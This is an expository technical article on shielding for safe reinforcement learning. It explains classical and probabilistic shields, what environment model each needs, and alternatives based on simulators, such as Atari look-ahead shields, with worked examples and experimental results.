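# Shielding in reinforcement learning when no abstraction or accurate simulator is available

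## What does a shield do, and what must it know about its environment?

A shield keeps a reinforcement-learning agent from doing harm by checking or restricting its actions at run time so that a stated safety requirement holds, both during learning and after deployment. Shielding comes from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves mathematically what a system can and cannot do. Because shielding relies on such proofs, someone must supply a model of the environment before an action can be proved safe. For many real tasks nobody has such a model, and much of the later research on shielding is about what to use instead.

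### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called the agent, through repeated attempts at a task. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total reward. This total usually includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, and is written r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

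The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function P. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. This probability depends only on the current state and action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery drone as its running example. Each cell of a grid map is a state, and the actions are the four compass directions. Wind makes the outcome uncertain. In a cell beside a building, "north" takes the drone one cell north with probability p and diagonally into the building with probability 1 − p.

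At the start of training, the agent does not know these probabilities. It has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it cannot foresee, and outside a simulation some of those actions do real damage. A designer can penalize crashes, but the agent must crash to receive the penalty, and even a trained agent that acts on its best current knowledge is not guaranteed to be safe. Könighofer and colleagues divide the remedies into reshaping the reward, adding a second cost function as a constraint, and blocking unsafe actions at run time, which includes shielding.

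Blocking unsafe actions presupposes a definition of "unsafe". A labelling function supplies the raw material: for each state it gives the safety-relevant facts that hold there. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Theory and Applications of Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take a driving task with three possible facts, "collision", "red-light" and "stop", and the requirement

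¬collision ∧ (red-light ⇒ stop),

that is, no collision, and if the light is red the car stands still. A state with the single label "red-light" breaks the requirement; a state with both "red-light" and "stop" meets it, and so does a state with no labels at all. A violation is a time step at which the requirement does not hold.

Labels describe only the present. A car heading for a cliff at full speed has no bad label until it goes over, and by then no action helps. A useful shield must therefore connect the agent's next action with labels that may appear many steps later.

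### How a classical shield comes about

Most later work starts from the construction in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, a 2018 conference paper by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues. Its clearest example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy, but it is not told how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

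The first step is to write the requirement in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not", such as G ("at every step from now on") and X ("at the next step"). "The tank never runs dry" becomes G(level > 0). Under the valve rule, which also needs X, a valve that is open now and closed at the next step must stay closed for the two steps after that. Classical shielding works only for safety properties, which have the form "something bad never happens". Formally, every run that breaks a safety property does so after finitely many steps, and no continuation can repair it.

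An algorithm then translates the formula into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that updates its state at each step from the current labels and the action. Some of its states count as safe, and a run satisfies the requirement if the automaton never leaves them. The automaton also keeps track of relevant past events, because whether the valve may close now depends on when it opened, which the water level does not show.

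The third ingredient is a safety-relevant abstraction, a reduced model of the environment that keeps only what is needed to tell whether an action can lead to a violation. For the tank, it is a second automaton that divides the water level into one-litre bands and lists which bands can follow which, given the valve setting. It contains no probabilities and nothing about energy. Alshiekh and colleagues require the abstraction to be conservative, meaning that every sequence of observations the real environment can produce must also be possible in the abstraction. The abstraction may also include events that never happen, although this restricts the agent more than necessary. If it omits an event that does happen, the guarantee no longer holds.

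The two automata form a safety game. Each position is a pair of states, one from each automaton, and the game for the tank has 602 positions. One player, called "the environment", picks the next observation from those that the abstraction permits, and the other player, called "the system", answers with an action. The system loses as soon as the safety automaton leaves its safe states. If the environment makes a move that the abstraction rules out, the system wins by definition, because the shield only has to be correct in environments that fit the abstraction.

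Solving the game means finding the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. Könighofer and colleagues describe this computation, which runs backwards, for the drone. It starts with the set of unsafe states, the buildings, and adds every state in which, for each action the agent could take, some response by the environment leads into the set. The first round adds cells where a gust could push the drone into a wall after either available move. The second adds cells from which the wind can force the drone into one of those cells, and so on until nothing changes. The states left outside the set form the winning region. The computation time grows linearly with the size of the game.

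In each position, the shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to lead to another position in the winning region. In the tank example, it blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because an opened valve must stay open for three seconds, and at 2 litres per second with no outflow the level would rise by 6 litres. This restriction follows from solving the game, since a level of 94 litres is neither unsafe in itself nor labelled as unsafe. Computing the whole shield took less than a second.

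### Before the choice or after it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) distinguish preemptive shielding, in which the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, from post-posed shielding, in which the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces the choice if it is unsafe. More recent papers use the terms pre-shield and post-shield.

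The difference matters mostly for learning. Several common RL algorithms have variants that accept a list of forbidden actions, and a pre-shield is simple to add to these. A post-shield works with any algorithm because it only overwrites the output. When it does so, however, the environment responds to the substitute instead of the action the agent proposed, and the algorithm has to decide which of the two to credit with the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the rejected proposal or giving it the reward that followed the substitute. Under both options, the final policy can still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. They also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. In a grid world with a moving obstacle, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment for rejected ones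 found the best route.

Classical shields guarantee correctness and minimal interference. Correctness means that every run the agent, shield and environment produce together satisfies the requirement, and that the agent always has at least one action left. This holds because a shielded agent that starts inside the winning region never leaves it. Minimal interference means that the shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safety. If the shield blocks an action, then in the game the environment could force a violation after that action, using only observations that the abstraction permits. One can construct an MDP that gives each such sequence of observations a positive probability. In this MDP, the blocked action makes a later violation possible no matter how the agent behaves afterwards. The MDP agrees with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, so it could be the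 real one, and the shield therefore had to block the action.

Both guarantees hold for any learning algorithm, but they depend on the abstraction. A vaguer abstraction gives the imaginary opponent more moves, so the shield forbids many more actions even though it still counts as "minimally" interfering. The experiments used good abstractions (exact ones for the grid worlds), and the results were correspondingly clear. In a driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In a small version of Pac-Man, the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode on.

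### When no action is free of risk

A classical shield guards against every possible outcome, however unlikely. If a sensor fails once in a million readings and a failure can cause a crash, then every action that relies on the sensor can lead to a crash, and the winning region may be empty. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) therefore keep the probabilities in the model and calculate how likely a violation is.

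They value an action by the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could still achieve after taking it. A short recursion computes this. Let V₀(s) be 1 if s is an unsafe state and 0 if it is not. For a horizon of h steps, V_h(s) stays 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere

V_h(s) = the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{h−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The risk of one particular action is the same sum without the minimum. Programs known as probabilistic model checkers carry out such calculations for very large MDPs.

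The look-ahead horizon h is the number of future steps that the shield examines before it accepts an action. It must be limited because an event with a small probability at every step becomes practically certain over time, so all actions look equally bad over an unlimited future. Jansen and colleagues also limit the horizon because their model was an approximation, and its errors accumulate as the horizon grows. Bounded safety is the requirement that no violation occurs within a fixed number of steps, either with certainty or with at least a stated probability.

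Once a shield has estimated the risk of each action, it must decide which actions to allow. Könighofer and colleagues use the simplest rule, which allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold ε. Jansen and colleagues use a relative rule, which allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest available action, for some δ between 0 and 1. Raising δ makes the shield stricter, from blocking nothing at δ = 0 to allowing only the safest actions at δ = 1. They also point out that an absolute threshold can block every action in a bad enough state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two rules. It applies an absolute threshold as long as some action meets it, and otherwise allows actions whose risk is close to that of the safest one.

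### An example with an edge

An agent can take action a, b or c. Each leads either to the edge of a drop or to a state without risk. The probability of reaching the edge is 0.1 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.3 for c. At the edge the agent can act once more, and even the best action there ends in a fall with probability 0.2.

Working backwards, the edge has the value 0.2 and the other state has the value 0. The risks of the three actions are therefore

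- a: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- b: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10
- c: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

With a threshold of 0.05, the shield allows only a. A threshold of 0.08 would also allow c, and a threshold of 0.01 would block all three actions. The relative rule with δ = 0.3 allows a and c, since 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.018 is below the lowest risk of 0.02. It blocks b because the product for b is 0.03, which is above the lowest risk. A classical shield cannot guarantee safety here because a fall is possible after each of the three actions, which puts the starting state outside the winning region.

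The risk of 0.02 for a assumes that the agent takes the safest action at the edge. Suppose that the task policy, which is trained to collect reward, instead selects an action there that ends in a fall nine times out of ten. Then the risk of a is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is over the threshold. The shield has to prevent this. No action at the edge has a risk below 0.05, so the shield selects the safest one, and the risk there stays at 0.2.

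### Small risks add up

That repair works at the edge because the shield leaves the agent no choice there. In most states the agent does have a choice, and it can take the full permitted risk repeatedly. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four decisions in a row. At each one, action A is harmless and action B leads to disaster with probability 0.1, and the probability of disaster within the four steps must be at most 0.1. The shield allows B every time, because an agent that takes B now and A from then on stays within the limit. An agent that takes B at all four decisions meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

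Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that when safety is probabilistic, no shield can fully match the classical guarantee of blocking every unsafe policy without interfering with any safe one. In their counterexample, the agent moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a harmless action and one that is certain to end badly, and the requirement allows a bad end with probability at most 0.5. A policy that takes the bad action in only one of the states is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. The shield has access only to the state the agent has reached. If it allows the bad action in both states, it permits the policy that always fails. If it blocks the action in either state, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit. A designer therefore has to relax either the safety guarantee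 or the guarantee of not interfering with safe policies.

Rules applied to each state separately, including the δ rule of Jansen and colleagues, do not guarantee safety over the whole run. Heck and colleagues construct shields that provide this guarantee. These shields record the history of the agent's choices and become more permissive as they process more of it, though this can require many recorded histories. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also ensures that an agent trained with the shield is safe, but the agent must learn over a larger set of states and actions, which may slow training. Both constructions assume an MDP whose safety-relevant probabilities are known.

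The simple rules have nevertheless done well in tests. Könighofer and colleagues trained the drone in a simulation where the wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing it off course, and compared thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 over a horizon of 20 steps. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. The drone also learned faster and earned more reward with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 than with no shield or a threshold of 0, which made it fly all the way round a building.

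Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man with a horizon of ten steps. Their abstraction leaves out which dots Pac-Man has eaten, because this affects the score but not whether a ghost catches him. This shrinks the MDP for the classic maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹², but computing the shield for the largest maze still took around six hours on a single processor thread. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 per cent. With three ghosts the share rose from 1 to 7 per cent, and with four the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield improved its scores. Several ghosts can take more than ten steps to encircle Pac-Man, and by the time the danger falls within the shield's horizon, he has no way out.

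### What the calculation used

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when. They argue that this need is unavoidable wherever the set of safe actions depends on the state. But "model" is a loose term here, because the arithmetic about the edge depended on five separate things, and a task may provide only some of them.

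- Labels. Something had to mark the fall as a violation. The shield takes the labels on trust: as Könighofer and colleagues note, it can keep the agent out of states marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.
- States. The calculation distinguished the starting point, the edge and the state without risk, and the shield must be able to tell at run time which of them the agent is in.
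- Possible transitions. The shield had to have the information that each of the three actions can lead to the edge, and that a fall can follow from there. A classical shield needs labels, states and possible transitions, and no probabilities.
- Probabilities. These separate a from b and c. They also decide whether a itself passes: if the best action at the edge failed with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2, the risk of a would be 0.06 and the shield would have to reject it too.
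- A fallback action. When the agent proposes b, something else has to happen, and at the edge, where every action exceeds the threshold, the shield still has to pick one. A classical shield gets its substitute from the winning region, which contains a safe action for every position. A probabilistic shield can use the action with the lowest computed risk, or a manoeuvre that the designer has fixed in advance, such as braking or landing.

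## Why is the required model often unavailable?

In the July lecture *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, Könighofer (2026) calls an accurate model of the environment the "central assumption" of shielding. The tank, drone and Pac-Man examples met this assumption easily because researchers had designed or programmed the environments themselves. Elsewhere, the model can be missing for different reasons, and a remedy for one often does not help with the others. Nobody may know how the environment behaves, or the rules may be known but too large to analyse. The agent may be unable to see which state it is in. A model written by hand also takes effort, can contain mistakes and can go out of date.

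### The dynamics are unknown

People often use reinforcement learning because they cannot write down how the environment will respond. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes known safety-relevant dynamics as a requirement "seldom met in practice".

Without a model, the agent can collect data, estimate a model from the data and then compute the shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* objects that the agent has no shield while it collects the data. In the edge example, trying each of the three actions 100 times would bring the agent to the edge about 90 times. Even if it always took the best action there, a real robot would fall about 18 times before it had the shield meant to prevent such accidents.

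Often, though, people can list the possible transitions without knowing their probabilities. For example, a map shows which cells a gust could push a drone into, but the probability of a gust at a particular corner has to be estimated from measurements. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore assumes that only the probabilities are unknown, and describes this as much more realistic than assuming exact probabilities.

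### The dynamics are known but too large to analyse

The dynamics of an Atari game are fully known, since its rules are a program that anyone can run in an emulator. The game's state fits into 128 bytes of memory, but these 1,024 bits allow 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations, or about 10³⁰⁸. A game reaches only some of them, but still far too many to list. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) rule out an exact safety check for Atari games, noting that the time it takes grows polynomially with the size of the system and in proportion to the look-ahead horizon. Könighofer and colleagues say that the best shielding methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

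The number of states grows quickly because each new variable multiplies it. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) models a single road junction, where the state consists of the number of cars waiting on each of four roads and the traffic-light controller's current command. Since a queue has no fixed maximum length, there are infinitely many states. The paper therefore sets a cut-off for each queue and treats all longer queues as equal to it. A cut-off of ten cars, for instance, leaves 11⁴ = 14,641 combinations of queue lengths, but the shield can no longer distinguish ten waiting cars from forty.

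### The agent sees only part of the state

A shield has to identify the current state in its model before it can judge an action. An Atari agent receives only the screen image, which is 210 by 160 pixels with three colour channels, and not the console's 128 bytes of memory, which determine what happens next. A single image doesn't show, for example, which way a ball is moving.

The usual model for such cases is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, which adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent has to infer the state from its past actions and observations, which makes planning much harder. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) points out that finding the policy with the highest expected reward is in general undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, even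 if the entire model is known.

Sometimes the agent observes everything it needs, but in a form that does not match the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software for which the user normally has to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the abstract model, for example by rounding continuous coordinates to grid cells. If the function returns the wrong cell, the shield evaluates the action in the wrong state, even if the model is accurate.

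### Someone has to write the model and keep it current

Pranger and Könighofer observe that RL researchers make little use of shielding even though its theory is well developed, and attribute this partly to the work of modelling. Their synthesis tool, Tempest, reads models written in the PRISM language, which many RL practitioners do not know. Whoever writes the model also has to decide which details of the environment matter for safety, and a wrong decision is easy to overlook. As Könighofer and colleagues note, if a dangerous state is labelled harmless in the model, the shield does not keep the agent out of it.

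A correct model can also become wrong later. The traffic study by Pranger and colleagues gives the example of a highway accident that sends so many cars onto smaller roads that a model of ordinary traffic no longer fits. Their shield balances queues and does not prevent collisions, but a safety shield would have the same problem. They update the model's probabilities during operation and recompute the shield at regular intervals. This handles changes in how often cars arrive, but the method assumes that the model's structure is known, so it does not add transitions that the designer left out.

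### What a wrong model does

In their November 2025 survey, Könighofer and colleagues list as a key point that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". By "world model" they mean a formal model of the environment, not the neural network that other researchers call by that name. They list "Shielding depends on a model" as a drawback of the method and explain that the problem must be well understood before anyone can formalise it.

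*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) calls an environment "compatible" if it meets its shield's assumptions. For a classical shield, this means the abstraction is conservative.

A small numerical error in the model can break a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose the model in the edge example gives action c a 0.2 chance of reaching the edge, but the true chance is 0.3. The shield computes a risk of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is below the threshold of 0.05, and allows c. The true risk is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so in 1,000 attempts the agent would fall about 60 times, although the designer had accepted at most 50. Rechecking the calculation would not reveal the error, because the error is in the model.

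Overestimating a risk makes the shield too strict. If the model put action a's chance of reaching the edge at 0.3 when it is really 0.1, the shield would reject the only action that meets the threshold. A missing transition can do more damage than a wrong probability in either direction. If the model omits the fall at the edge, all three actions appear to have no risk, and the shield allows even b, whose true risk is 0.10. This omission would also mislead a classical shield, whereas confusing 0.2 with 0.3 would not.

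A high reward does not indicate that the model is right. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested shields whose probabilities were simple estimates from data, in a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man. With small to moderate amounts of data, these shields frequently missed the required level of safety, even though the agents often collected high rewards. Shields that allowed for the estimation error met the requirement in the same tests. The measurements are rough because each run was judged on only 15 test episodes.

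### How little the model can contain

Traditional shielding needs only a safety-relevant abstraction of the environment for its long-term guarantees. As Alshiekh and colleagues point out, this abstraction can have finitely many states even if the environment has infinitely many, and the effort of computing the shield does not depend on the parts left out. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) therefore overstate the requirement when they write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* that these guarantees rely on a "complete model of the environment".

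Alshiekh and colleagues presented this as an improvement over earlier methods, which computed the entire controller from a model. They criticised those methods for needing a faithful abstraction that is "difficult to obtain in practice". Later researchers have made much the same complaint about shielding itself. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024), for example, describes the original assumptions as "quite restrictive". A shield needs a much smaller model than a full controller does, but even the small model must include everything dangerous that can happen.

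A designer who lacks probabilities can also use a classical shield instead. Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate this with a second drone whose behaviour is unknown. They model it as trying to collide with the agent's drone, so the safety guarantee holds whatever it does. The shielded agent never violated the safety requirement and learned its delivery task in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed. In a more crowded environment, though, this worst-case assumption may leave the agent with no safe action.

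### Shielding without seeing the whole state

Carr and colleagues extend this approach to agents that see only part of the state. Their shield tracks the belief support, which is the set of states the environment could be in, given the actions and observations so far. For example, suppose an agent last saw a patrolling robot in cell 5 of a corridor, and the robot moves at most one cell per step. Two steps later, the robot could be in any of cells 3 to 7, except those the agent can see are empty.

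After each action, the shield replaces the set of possible states with all their possible successors and removes those that do not fit the new observation. It permits an action only if every set that could result is "winning", meaning that some policy can still meet the requirement with certainty, whichever state in the set is the real one. The shield ignores probabilities because any chance of a collision, even one in a million, rules out certainty.

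The shield therefore needs the states, the actions, the possible starting states, the observations that each state can produce and the possible transitions. It does not need the transition probabilities or the rewards. How accurate the list of transitions has to be depends on the requirement:

- If the agent only has to avoid bad states, the list may include transitions that never happen, but it must not omit any that can. (The sentence introducing this theorem in the paper has the condition the wrong way round, but the formal definition is clear.)
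- If the agent must also be able to reach a goal with probability 1, the list has to be exactly right. An invented transition could make a dead end look as if it had a way out.

With a less accurate list, it is generally impossible to construct a shield with the same hard guarantees.

A shield that meets only the looser condition avoids bad states but can end up blocking every action. Carr and colleagues therefore use stricter shields, which also keep the agent out of dead ends. Even these shields cannot force the agent to go to the goal. An agent that keeps trying all permitted actions will get there eventually, but there is no limit on how long this takes.

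The researchers tested the method in six grid worlds, with tasks such as avoiding moving robots or reaching a goal on limited fuel. Over 5,000 episodes, each with at most one violation, an unshielded agent averaged 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 afterwards. The shielded agent had none in either phase. Giving the agent the belief support as extra information, without a shield, did not make it safe. Agents that started with a shield that was gradually removed did much better, with 27 violations during learning and 5 afterwards. The researchers had models of all six grid worlds, so the shielded agent's results confirm that the shield works when the list of transitions is right. Drawing up such a list for a city street would be much harder.

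### Generating the model from code

When the environment is itself a program, software can sometimes generate the model. Pranger and Könighofer do this for grid worlds. Their library MiniGridSafe extends MiniGrid, a popular collection of small RL environments, with slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat and additional moving characters. It generates a model in the PRISM language from the definition of a grid world. A second library, TempestPy, computes the shield and connects it to the training program. Because the environment and the model come from the same definition, they match "by construction", and the user does not have to write a translation function.

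In one test, the agent has to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping north or south. Shielded agents with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 had only a few accidents and earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

The automatic translation works only for MiniGridSafe. For any other environment, the user has to supply the model and the translation function. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add translations for Isaac Lab, a robotics library, and for PettingZoo's multi-agent environments. Even with a translator for Atari games, Tempest could not analyse the resulting models, because it currently has to represent every state individually and so can handle only small state spaces.

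## Can a simulator replace a hand-written model?

An Atari emulator, a program that reproduces the behaviour of the console's hardware, can compute the next state from a given state and action without listing all of a game's states. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) uses this to build a shield without an abstraction. The bounded prescience shield tries out the agent's next few moves in the emulator before the agent makes them, so it examines only the small part of the game reachable in those moves.

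### Trying out moves in the emulator

At each step, the shield saves the emulator's state and runs the agent's policy forward for H steps, the look-ahead horizon. A labelling function marks each state reached as safe or unsafe. The shield then restores the saved state. If every state was safe, it lets the agent's action through; otherwise, it tries other sequences of actions.

An action passes if at least one H-step sequence starting with it contains no unsafe state. The agents in the study rank all available actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked one that passes. If none passes, the agent's original choice stands. In Freeway, where the player guides a bird across a busy road, the shield blocks "up" when that move would put the bird in front of a car, and otherwise does not intervene.

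The idea is old. In a shorter conference version of the paper, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) compare the shield to a rudimentary chess computer, which searches every combination of moves up to some depth before it plays.

### What five steps of look-ahead fixed

To test the shield, the researchers wrote 43 safety properties for some 30 Atari games. The labelling functions work from the number of lives left, the score, or the colours and positions of pixels on the screen. Two groups of properties should be easy to satisfy:

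- A property is "shallow" if a safe strategy was still available at most ten frames before any violation. In Assault, a gun overheats if the player fires too often, and holding fire prevents this right up to the last frame.
- A property is "minimal" if a player who violates it cannot reach even 10 per cent of the human reference score. Missing all the pins in Bowling is such a violation.

Many of the others are hard even for people, such as never losing a life.

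Giacobbe and Kroening first tested seven pre-trained agents without a shield. Each agent played from 30 starting points, which differed in how long the game ran before the agent took over. The games are otherwise deterministic, so one run from each starting point is enough to show how the agent behaves from there. Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, only 72 were free of violations in all 30 runs. All seven agents violated the same 24 of the 43 properties at least once, including one of the shallow ones. Agents with higher rewards tended to be safer (the correlation was 0.69), but none of the learning methods reached a safety score of 50 per cent.

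The researchers then added a shield with a five-step horizon to two of the agents, DQN and IQN, without retraining them. With the shield, both satisfied the shallow properties in every run. The conference version reports the same result for all six agents it covers. On the accompanying poster, Giacobbe and colleagues list the four shallow properties: overheating in Assault, stepping out of bounds in Double Dunk, a fuel rule in Gravitar and surfacing too early in Seaquest. The shield also corrected violations of some harder properties that an agent had already satisfied from most starting points.

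The shield made no difference for many properties. With or without it, the DQN agent violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, and the IQN agent violated 21. The paper concludes that the shield improves safety "across all games", but this can only be true on average, because the DQN agent's other 17 properties cover at most 17 of the roughly 30 games.

Rewards rose only slightly. The researchers suggest this is why ordinary training doesn't remove the violations, since an agent that learns from the score gains little by avoiding them.

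### The cost of looking further

An Atari agent can choose among 18 actions at each step, so there are 18⁵ = 1,889,568 sequences of five actions. A program that simulates each shared beginning only once needs about two million emulator steps to cover them all. At 10,000 steps per second, one decision would take over three minutes. A horizon of ten steps raises the number of sequences to about 3.6 trillion.

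The shield rarely has to search this much. The agent's own plan is usually safe for the next five steps, and confirming this takes five emulator steps. The shield also keeps a record of unsafe sequences from one decision to the next. Its decisions are slowest when no safe sequence exists, because it can establish this only by trying every sequence.

Even so, the computation required grows exponentially with the horizon. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method is unusable in most cases during training, when an agent makes millions of decisions, and is limited at deployment to short horizons such as five steps.

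### Dangers that begin beyond the horizon

Bounded prescience shielding looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so it can detect a danger too late to avoid it. Pac-Man's shield had the same weakness, since he could no longer escape by the time several ghosts came within its horizon. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates the problem with a robot between two vats of acid. The robot can look two cells ahead, which is enough to avoid the first vat, but a conveyor belt leads to the second, which is too far away for it to see.

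Suppose the belt takes eight steps to carry the robot to the acid, and the robot cannot get off. With a horizon of five, the shield allows the robot to step onto the belt because the next five steps are safe, and it allows the following steps for the same reason. Once the acid is five steps away, every sequence of actions ends in it, and the shield returns control to the agent's policy. Each check was correct about the next five steps, but the robot could have avoided the acid only by staying off the belt.

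The horizon must therefore be at least as long as the time between the last action that could prevent a violation and the violation. For the belt, that is eight steps, and with 18 actions to choose from at each step, there are 11 billion possible sequences. In Bowling, the throw happens hundreds of frames before the ball misses the pins, which is too far ahead for any exhaustive search.

A classical shield avoids this weakness by keeping the agent in the winning region. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) therefore likens classical shielding to bounded prescience shielding with an infinite horizon.

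### Simulating what to do instead

When a shield rejects an action, several safe alternatives may remain, and a poor choice can leave the agent safe but stuck. Simulated look-ahead can also help here, and *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) uses it to choose among the alternatives.

Dyna-Q is a learning algorithm for environments with a finite number of states. It keeps a table of Q-values, each of which estimates the total future reward after taking a certain action in a certain state. It updates the table from real experience and from extra experience that it generates with a model of the environment. The predictive shield works on a trained agent of this kind:

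1. It checks whether the agent's policy stays safe for the next N steps. If so, the agent proceeds.
2. If not, it copies the Q-values of all states within reach.
3. It simulates many moves from these states, replaces every unsafe move with a safe one, and updates the copied values with the results.
4. The agent chooses its action from the updated copy, and the shield checks this action again before the agent carries it out.

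The copied values thus reflect how the shield will interfere later. In one test, the agent learned a route through a small grid world, and the researchers then blocked it with new obstacles. Without a shield, the agent ran into them. With a simple shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop", it stood in front of them forever. With N = 1, the agent found a way round that was on average only 6 per cent longer than the shortest path.

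In a second test, a gate that had been open during training stayed shut until the third time step. The simple shield did slightly better because waiting was the best plan. If the gate had stayed shut until the seventh step or later, a detour would have been faster, and the predictive shield could have switched to it.

The method still needs a safety model. Jin and colleagues assume that someone supplies a model of the possible transitions and a safety controller that gives at least one safe action for every state in which it operates. The safety guarantee depends on both. The model used for the simulated moves can be learned or be a simulator, and errors in it reduce reward without endangering the agent. The paper presents the approach as robust to differences between simulation and reality, but in both tests only the learned values were out of date, and the safety controller still had correct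 information about the obstacles and the gate.

Moving obstacles are harder. If an obstacle can move one cell per step in any of the four directions, it could be in any of 25 cells after three steps. That is more than half the cells in even the largest grid in these experiments, which had 49. Even on such small grids, increasing the look-ahead from N = 1 to N = 2 in the first test raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

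### What the simulator has to provide

Bounded prescience shielding replaces the hand-written model with a high-fidelity simulator, a program that reproduces the environment closely enough to test an action's consequences before the agent takes it. This is easy in the Atari experiments because the emulator is the environment. Outside video games, each of the things the emulator provides can be hard to get.

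This shield needs the simulator at every step the agent takes, whereas a robot trained in simulation can normally work without it after training. He et al., who replace the simulator with a learned model, point out that this requirement may be difficult to meet when the simulation takes a lot of computation.

The simulator also has to run much faster than the task. If a robot chooses among four actions ten times a second, a full search over five steps covers 1,364 simulated moves. The shield has a tenth of a second to complete that search, so the simulator would have to run more than a thousand times faster than real time.

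Each search must start from the agent's exact current state. The shield can copy an Atari game's memory, registers and timers without error, so it does not have to infer the state from the screen. A physical robot has to estimate its surroundings from sensors, and it may have no sensor for some relevant quantities, such as the friction of a wet floor.

Randomness increases the computation a shield needs. Researchers often make Atari games less predictable with "sticky actions", where the game repeats the previous action with a set probability, such as 25 per cent. Over five steps, a single planned sequence can unfold in up to 32 ways, and the shield has to check them all or estimate how likely the bad ones are. Giacobbe and Kroening varied only the starting point in their experiments.

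### When the simulator differs from the world

Finally, the simulator has to match reality, and the Atari results cannot show what happens when it does not. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, says that no simulator is perfect. It describes the "reality gap" as many separate gaps, one for each physical mechanism that a simulation reproduces inaccurately.

In *Into My Arms* (2026), researchers trained a robot in simulation to move a load from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, so the robot learned to push hard against it, which would have tipped over the real chair. The researchers solved this by enlarging the simulated chair's outline, so that the robot learned to keep clear of it. They did not use a shield, but a look-ahead shield using the same simulator would have allowed the pushing, however long its horizon, because the simulated chair could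 not fall over. The simulator's error is equivalent to a missing transition in a hand-written model.

Good performance after the move to hardware does not rule out such errors. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that a robot may place objects accurately while exceeding its force limits, or that a safety mechanism may intervene too late.

One remedy for an inaccurate simulator is to train in many variants of it, for example with different friction or masses. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) builds uncertainty about the gap between simulator and reality into the safety constraints during training, and reports tests of the resulting policies on two kinds of real robot. This makes the policy itself more cautious but adds no check at run time.

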